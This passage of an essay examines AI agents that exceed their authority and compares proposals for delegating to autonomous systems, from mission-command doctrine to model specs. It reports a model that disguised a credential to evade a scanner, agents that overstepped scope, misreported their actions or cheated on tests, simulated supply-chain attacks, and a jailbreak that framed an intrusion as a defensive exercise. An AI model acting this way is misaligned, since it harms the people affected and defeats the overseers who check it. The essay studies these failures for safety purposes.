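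In another case, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and an automatic scanner blocked it. The model then disguised its access credential so that the scanner would not recognise it, and openly told the user what it was doing. The safeguard was too narrow because it checked each action separately, so it could miss what a series of actions was meant to achieve. But the safeguard's poor design is only part of the explanation, because the model's own account shows that it was deliberately evading the scanner.

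OpenAI paused access to the model because of such incidents. It restored limited access after adding a monitor that follows a whole run and can interrupt it.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the bar for "staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, it also failed to report accurately what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes continued without asking the user's permission and used external tools when this was unsafe.

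The same model had improved on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

Training an agent to be less lazy could also make it more likely to overstep its permissions. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that an agent meets an obstacle in each of ten tasks. Six need more work, and four need the user's permission. An agent that pushes through every obstacle finishes all ten tasks, while an agent that asks for permission when it needs to finishes six and has four waiting. A grader that counted only finished tasks would score the first agent higher, and training with that grader would make agents less lazy but also less likely to ask for permission. The multitask model predicts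 this result when the principal measures completion but not restraint.

Jain's description does not show that this happened. A model could overstep in the same way if it forgot a restriction or had vague permissions. An inaccurate report could be deliberate or an honest mistake like the top agent's in the clinic experiment. OpenAI planned to investigate why the model had become worse.

OpenAI had described the earlier GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports a less favourable result from simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install) in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6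 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests.

These findings can both be true, because a model may improve on many tests and get worse on one kind. AISI also ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

In some runs, AISI had told the model that anything not listed as in scope was outside the authorised environment, and the model attacked anyway, so a missing instruction cannot explain those runs. The model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. AISI had listed what was allowed, so when the model relied on the lack of an explicit ban, it may have misread the instruction or looked for a loophole.

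### Who reports the incidents

Companies decide how much outsiders learn about many of these failures. OpenAI chose the dates covered by the investigation of the Hugging Face incident and could remove non-public information from the report. It could also have legally prevented METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. Wijk and colleagues also stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

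The number of incidents is also a poor guide to how often agents overstep. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym tests, but the exact number is not public. The 1,200 that used the message board would be 6 per cent of the agents if there were 20,000, or 2 per cent if there were 60,000. Neither figure would apply to agents that customers use, because OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold in a later version of the test.

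Comparing companies is also difficult, because one that monitors its agents closely may report more incidents than one whose agents behave worse but are seldom checked. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes that Anthropic and Meta later made similar admissions about their own systems.

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed. METR would be more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It argues that investigators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model was behaving better or just hiding its misbehaviour better.

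## Proposals for delegating to autonomous systems

Writers on command, economics and AI have proposed ways to prevent failures like those at OpenAI. Many of the proposals treat the machine as a kind of subordinate, so their value depends on which lessons about human subordinates also apply to machines.

### Machines compared with human subordinates

A machine has no pension to protect or promotion to win, so it has no exact counterpart to the captain who acts cautiously or ambitiously for the sake of his career. Economists who study delegation between people usually take the agent's goals as given and ask how pay or penalties can bring his actions in line with the principal's goals. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, argue that AI raises the more basic question of how to give the agent suitable goals.

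They also think the difference is smaller than it looks. An employer pays a bonus because he can't remove the employee's dislike of hard work, and programmers likewise have to work around software they can't rewrite. Parents and military leaders do try to change what people want.

Reinforcement learning makes the two cases more alike, because the developer rewards behaviour instead of writing the goals in directly. But in the multitask model, a bonus affects the agent only while the principal offers it, whereas a machine's training rewards end before it reaches the user and the habits remain. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cheated in METR's test with nothing to gain. Headquarters could change the ambitious captain's behaviour by counting fords as well as bridges. An army that had bought a machine with a similar habit would have to get the developer to retrain it, because scoring its missions differently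 would not change the habit.

A machine may also lack the background knowledge that a subordinate uses to interpret an order. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves some situations uncovered, as nearly all contracts do. Contracts between people still work because law and custom supply the missing terms. A homeowner does not have to tell a roofer not to throw the old tiles into the neighbour's garden. Implicit intent fills similar gaps in a military order, and a machine would need some way to fill them too.

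Korinek and Balwit doubted in 2022 that AI systems could do this. In their example, a man tells his phone to "call Jon", and it wakes his boss at 11 p.m. instead of ringing his brother Jonathan. Newer models can sometimes fill in what an instruction leaves out. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol usually kept to restrictions that nobody had passed on to it, although a cheaper model was much less reliable. Even a model that can predict what people usually want may fail to predict what a particular commander wants on a given day.

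The main advantage of delegating to a machine is that the principal can test it thoroughly first. Shattuck and Woods gave each company commander two surprises. A developer could give a machine 2,000, and could repeat any of them with one sentence of the order changed, whereas a captain would remember the first attempt. However, a model may behave differently when a scenario looks like a test. Copies of a machine also share their faults. If each of 100 officers has a 1 per cent chance of misreading an order, about one will misread it, and his neighbours may notice. But 100 copies of one program, given the same order in the same circumstances, may all misread it.

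### Whose goals the machine serves

Korinek and Balwit divide delegation into three steps. The principal works out what she wants, conveys it to the agent, and relies on the agent to carry it out. Suppose a developer tells a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for as long as possible, and is dismayed when the system makes them more politically polarised. The system pursued the goal he gave it, but he had not thought through what else he cared about.

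If the operator learns of the polarisation and carries on regardless, the system is doing what he wants at other people's expense, so clearer orders would not help. Korinek and Balwit call this a failure of social alignment, as distinct from direct alignment with the operator's goals. The simulated consultancy that planned to find vulnerable borrowers for a bank arguably served its client in the same way.

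Korinek and Balwit therefore want society to set rules for AI systems themselves as well as for the people who operate them. A regulator can check one lending algorithm for bias more easily than the separate decisions of many loan officers. Korinek and Balwit accept that such rules can cover only matters on which people broadly agree. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not test any particular rule.

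### Deciding in advance

Kenneth Payne, in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* (2015), expected very fast machines to interpret and carry out an order before a commander could step in to correct them. He contrasted this with the common complaint that satellite links let generals interfere in small decisions.

A commander can write goals and rules of engagement into a machine beforehand, but Payne argued that people often discover what they want, and how hard they are willing to fight for it, only as events unfold. A general may decide that a town is not worth taking only when he learns how many civilians are still there. If the machine needed his approval before acting, he could change the order, but the machine would lose much of its speed. Payne accepted this delay where it is better to lose a robot than to kill the wrong people, but thought it a poor strategy against an enemy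 whose machines do not wait. His argument applies mainly to fast-moving fights, since a machine inspecting a pipeline usually has time to wait for approval.

US policy requires human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons but does not specify how much. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. According to the Modern War Institute, the directive also requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the system uses force. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that select human targets and use force against them.

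Devitt (2023) proposes in *Meaningful Human Command* that commanders deliberate in advance about what a machine may do while nobody can intervene. They would record their decisions in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. The control directive would cover the types of mission the commander authorises, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the machine must keep.

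The commander would first work with the machine in simulation. The simulation would slow down actions that normally take milliseconds, so that he could examine each decision, and speed up an ocean crossing that takes weeks. He would also have to consider what happens if the machine does nothing. Devitt asks whether an unmanned vessel should help a stranded boat if this would reveal the vessel's position.

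Devitt acknowledges a serious problem with the medical model. Advance care directives have helped some patients, but there is much evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely follows the course that people planned for, and war is no more predictable. Devitt replies that an army can limit a machine to authorised actions, and that the machine will be unable to depart from them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did depart from their authorised actions, so this reply works only if something outside the machine enforces the limits.

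A signed directive also does not prove that anyone thought carefully about it. The officers who spoke to Wong and Gerras had signed for counselling sessions that never took place. Devitt presents the directive as a method still to be developed and reports no trial of it.

### A language for orders

In *Delegation Architectures* (2005), Christopher Miller asked how a busy operator can direct an unmanned aircraft without controlling every movement or leaving everything to it. He distinguished five kinds of instruction and specified the machine's duty in response to each. The examples in this table apply them to the bridge.

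| The operator gives | The machine's duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't | Get the column across the river |
| A plan | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it can't | Drive to the bridge and guard both ends |
| Something to avoid | Avoid it, or report that it can't | Stay out of the village |
| Something to include | Do it, or report that it can't | Keep a camera on the road |
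| Priorities | Choose what serves them best | The column matters more than the bridge |

Giving a machine only a goal or only a plan is risky. If it has only a goal, it may pursue it by means that its operator would have forbidden. A machine with only a plan must follow it even when circumstances change, so it would keep guarding the bridge after the column had left for the ford. Miller expected operators to combine the two methods. The duty to report that he proposed for machines also provides a safe exit of the kind that OpenAI's agents lacked when they faced impossible tasks.

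In one prototype, an operator planned a mission for unmanned combat aircraft by choosing a "play", much as a sports coach does. To attack an airfield, he had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. He could add more detail or let the software complete the plan. The software would report problems, such as a target too far away for the aircraft's fuel. He could plan a mission for several aircraft with as few as five selections.

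Another prototype used priorities to divide communications capacity among units. A commander might give requests for weather information a value of 0.2 in general, but 0.8 when a reconnaissance mission needed the information from a particular satellite. If his superior valued a request at 0.7 and he valued it at 0.5, the system could use the average, 0.6, or the superior's figure. Using the superior's figure would prevent control loss at that step, but would ignore anything the commander knew about local needs.

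The prototype for aircraft did not yet accept goals or prohibitions, the two kinds of instruction closest to a commander's intent and its limits. Miller acknowledged that his team had not yet rigorously tested whether either system improved operators' performance. Related experiments with people supervising several robots were under way.

### Earning trust and enforcing permission

A commander also needs grounds to trust the machine that receives the order, which better wording does not provide. In a 2019 article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Mark McCallum argues that mission command works between people because armed forces train, examine and re-examine them. A commander can rely on a pilot he has never met because he trusts the system that qualified her. McCallum suggests qualifying autonomous systems for particular missions in the same way, and testing them again as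 they learn or conditions change.

Someone would also have to approve the data used to train and test these systems. In military aviation, engineers are responsible for the aircraft and operational staff for the crew's competence, but a machine that learns falls partly under both. McCallum therefore thinks defence departments would need new authorities to approve the data.

McCallum distinguishes behaviour that conforms to procedure from performance that delivers what the organisation needs. The distinction matters because Merton's over-devoted official could pass any test of conformity while failing the people he was supposed to serve. Tests of performance can also be hard to interpret, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. McCallum relies on the analogy with aviation and does not explain how to write a mission order for a machine.

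Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that commanders should not rely on a machine to restrain itself, because an enemy may be able to persuade it not to. He cites an attack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers got a model to do most of the work of an intrusion against about 30 organisations by presenting the task as an authorised defensive exercise.

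Oktenli proposes using a separate mechanism that the model cannot influence to decide whether an action is authorised. Before a high-stakes action, the machine would wait a limited time for authorisation and abort if none arrived. It could reposition itself or collect more data on its own, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's approval.

He reports no test of this design. The nearest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who reduced overstepping by adding a separate check to their office agents. Their result supports checking permission outside the agents, but nobody in the experiment tried to deceive the check, as an enemy would.

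Oktenli also warns that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm. Setting a machine's authority by the stakes of each action does not fully solve this, because four vehicles might each make a small, reversible move and together leave a road unguarded. A monitor that tracks the whole operation, like the one OpenAI added to its long-running model, would be more likely to detect the gap.

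Aborting by default also has a drawback, because an enemy can stop the machine by jamming the radio. This may be acceptable for an attack that can wait until tomorrow, but not for a system that protects a ship from incoming missiles.

### Rules and judgement in AI design

Companies that make AI models for the public also have to choose between control by rules and control by purpose. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which mostly explains what a model should consider and leaves the weighing to the model. The company previously used a list of standalone principles, but came to believe that models need to understand the reasons for a principle in order to apply it well in new situations.

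Anthropic also argues that training a model on a narrow rule can teach it more than its developer intended. If a model were trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this does not serve the person, it might come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person". This would resemble the rigidity that Merton described in officials, though it would come from training rather than a career. Anthropic presents this argument as its current understanding, not an established result.

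The constitution also has some firm rules. For instance, Claude should never give significant help to an attack with biological weapons. It also should not undermine appropriate human oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. Anthropic explains that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on ranked instructions. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority under what OpenAI calls the chain of command. Users and developers can override defaults but not hard rules. The model should refuse to help anyone make a bomb, but it can give a user a joking insult on request, despite a general policy against abuse.

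OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. A model may use the company's broad goals to interpret unclear guidance, but not to overrule an instruction. Mission command gives subordinates more freedom, since they may depart from an order that no longer serves its purpose. OpenAI's reason for the restriction is that people disagree about what is good for society, and greater intelligence does not settle such disagreements. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone who used the models.

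OpenAI relies on judgement too, especially for agents that act with little supervision. It wants them to keep their actions in proportion to the task, avoid unpleasant surprises, and prefer reversible steps. An agent has to weigh these limits against finishing the work quickly and well.

Anthropic recognises that firm rules make behaviour more predictable, violations easier to identify and a model harder to manipulate. An auditor can much more easily check whether an agent sent a payment without approval than whether it weighed several considerations sensibly. Anthropic thinks rules make most sense where mistakes would do serious harm, where judgement may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Cohen's employment counsellors show the danger of trusting judgement too far, since they used theirs to help employers discriminate.

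A rule resists manipulation only if the manipulator cannot fake the facts the rule depends on. The rule "attack only in authorised exercises" would not have prevented the 2025 intrusion, because the model believed the exercise was authorised, but a rule requiring confirmation from a separate system might have. GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulated tests showed that clear wording is not always enough either. The strongest rules are therefore those that something outside the model can enforce, but any outside mechanism enforcing a rule such as "be fair to the customer" would have to use its own judgement.

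OpenAI tests its models on scenarios that cover as much of the Model Spec as possible. It reports that compliance has improved broadly over time, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer policies. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, objects that the spec's examples often assume convenient circumstances. Hard cases matter more, as they did in Shattuck and Woods's exercise.

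Compliance tests cannot show whether rules or judgement work better, because a model can comply perfectly with a badly written document. A more direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on rules alone and one on the same rules with reasons, then compare their behaviour in situations the rules' writers did not foresee.

### An order for an unmanned unit

Several of these proposals can be combined in a single order. Suppose four unmanned vehicles with cameras and machine guns replace the company at the bridge. Their commander might write:

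- Purpose: get the supply column across the river safely.
- End state: by dusk, every truck is on the far bank and all four vehicles are ready for a new task.
- Task: guard the bridge, where the column should arrive at about three o'clock.
- Limits: do not fire without a person's approval. Do not enter the village. Keep at least two vehicles at the bridge until headquarters releases them.
- Stop and ask: if the column changes its route, if civilians block the bridge, or if the purpose seems to require breaking a limit.
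- If nobody answers within ten minutes: stay within the limits and protect the column as well as possible.

At noon, headquarters diverts the column to the ford. At two o'clock, one of the vehicles detects the trucks on the other road. The unit's order, unlike the lieutenant's, includes the reason the trucks matter, so the unit reports what it has seen and asks for instructions.

If nobody answers, the unit sends two vehicles to the ford. The limits keep two at the bridge in case headquarters still wants it guarded. Two vehicles may be too few to protect either crossing, but the commander can reverse the move when contact returns.

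The order still has weaknesses. An enemy could fake a message about the ford to draw vehicles away from the bridge. The commander could require the column itself to confirm any change of route, but then all four vehicles would stay where they were if the column's radio had failed. He should also enforce the ban on firing with a lock that the driving software cannot open. If one vehicle passes orders to the others, each should receive the limits directly from headquarters, because agents can leave out such limits when they delegate.

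Questions also take up the commander's time. If he had 40 such units and each asked one question an hour, he would get a question every 90 seconds. He would be as overloaded as Shafley was by his night-time telephone calls. The order should therefore limit questions to decisions that are hard to reverse or that depend on something only headquarters knows.

The commander could rehearse the order in simulation before using it. He would write down what he wanted the unit to do in each situation, then compare its decisions with what he had written. Human company commanders matched their superiors' intent in only 34 per cent of decisions on the strictest count, so he should not assume that a clear order is enough.

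The commander could then change one detail at a time. If the vehicles go to the ford only when the order mentions the column, they are using the stated purpose. If they stay at the bridge whenever the simulation awards points for time spent there, they are pursuing the measure instead. The commander may find that he disagrees with his written answers once he watches the situations in simulation. Payne described this difficulty, but in a rehearsal the commander still has time to rewrite the order.
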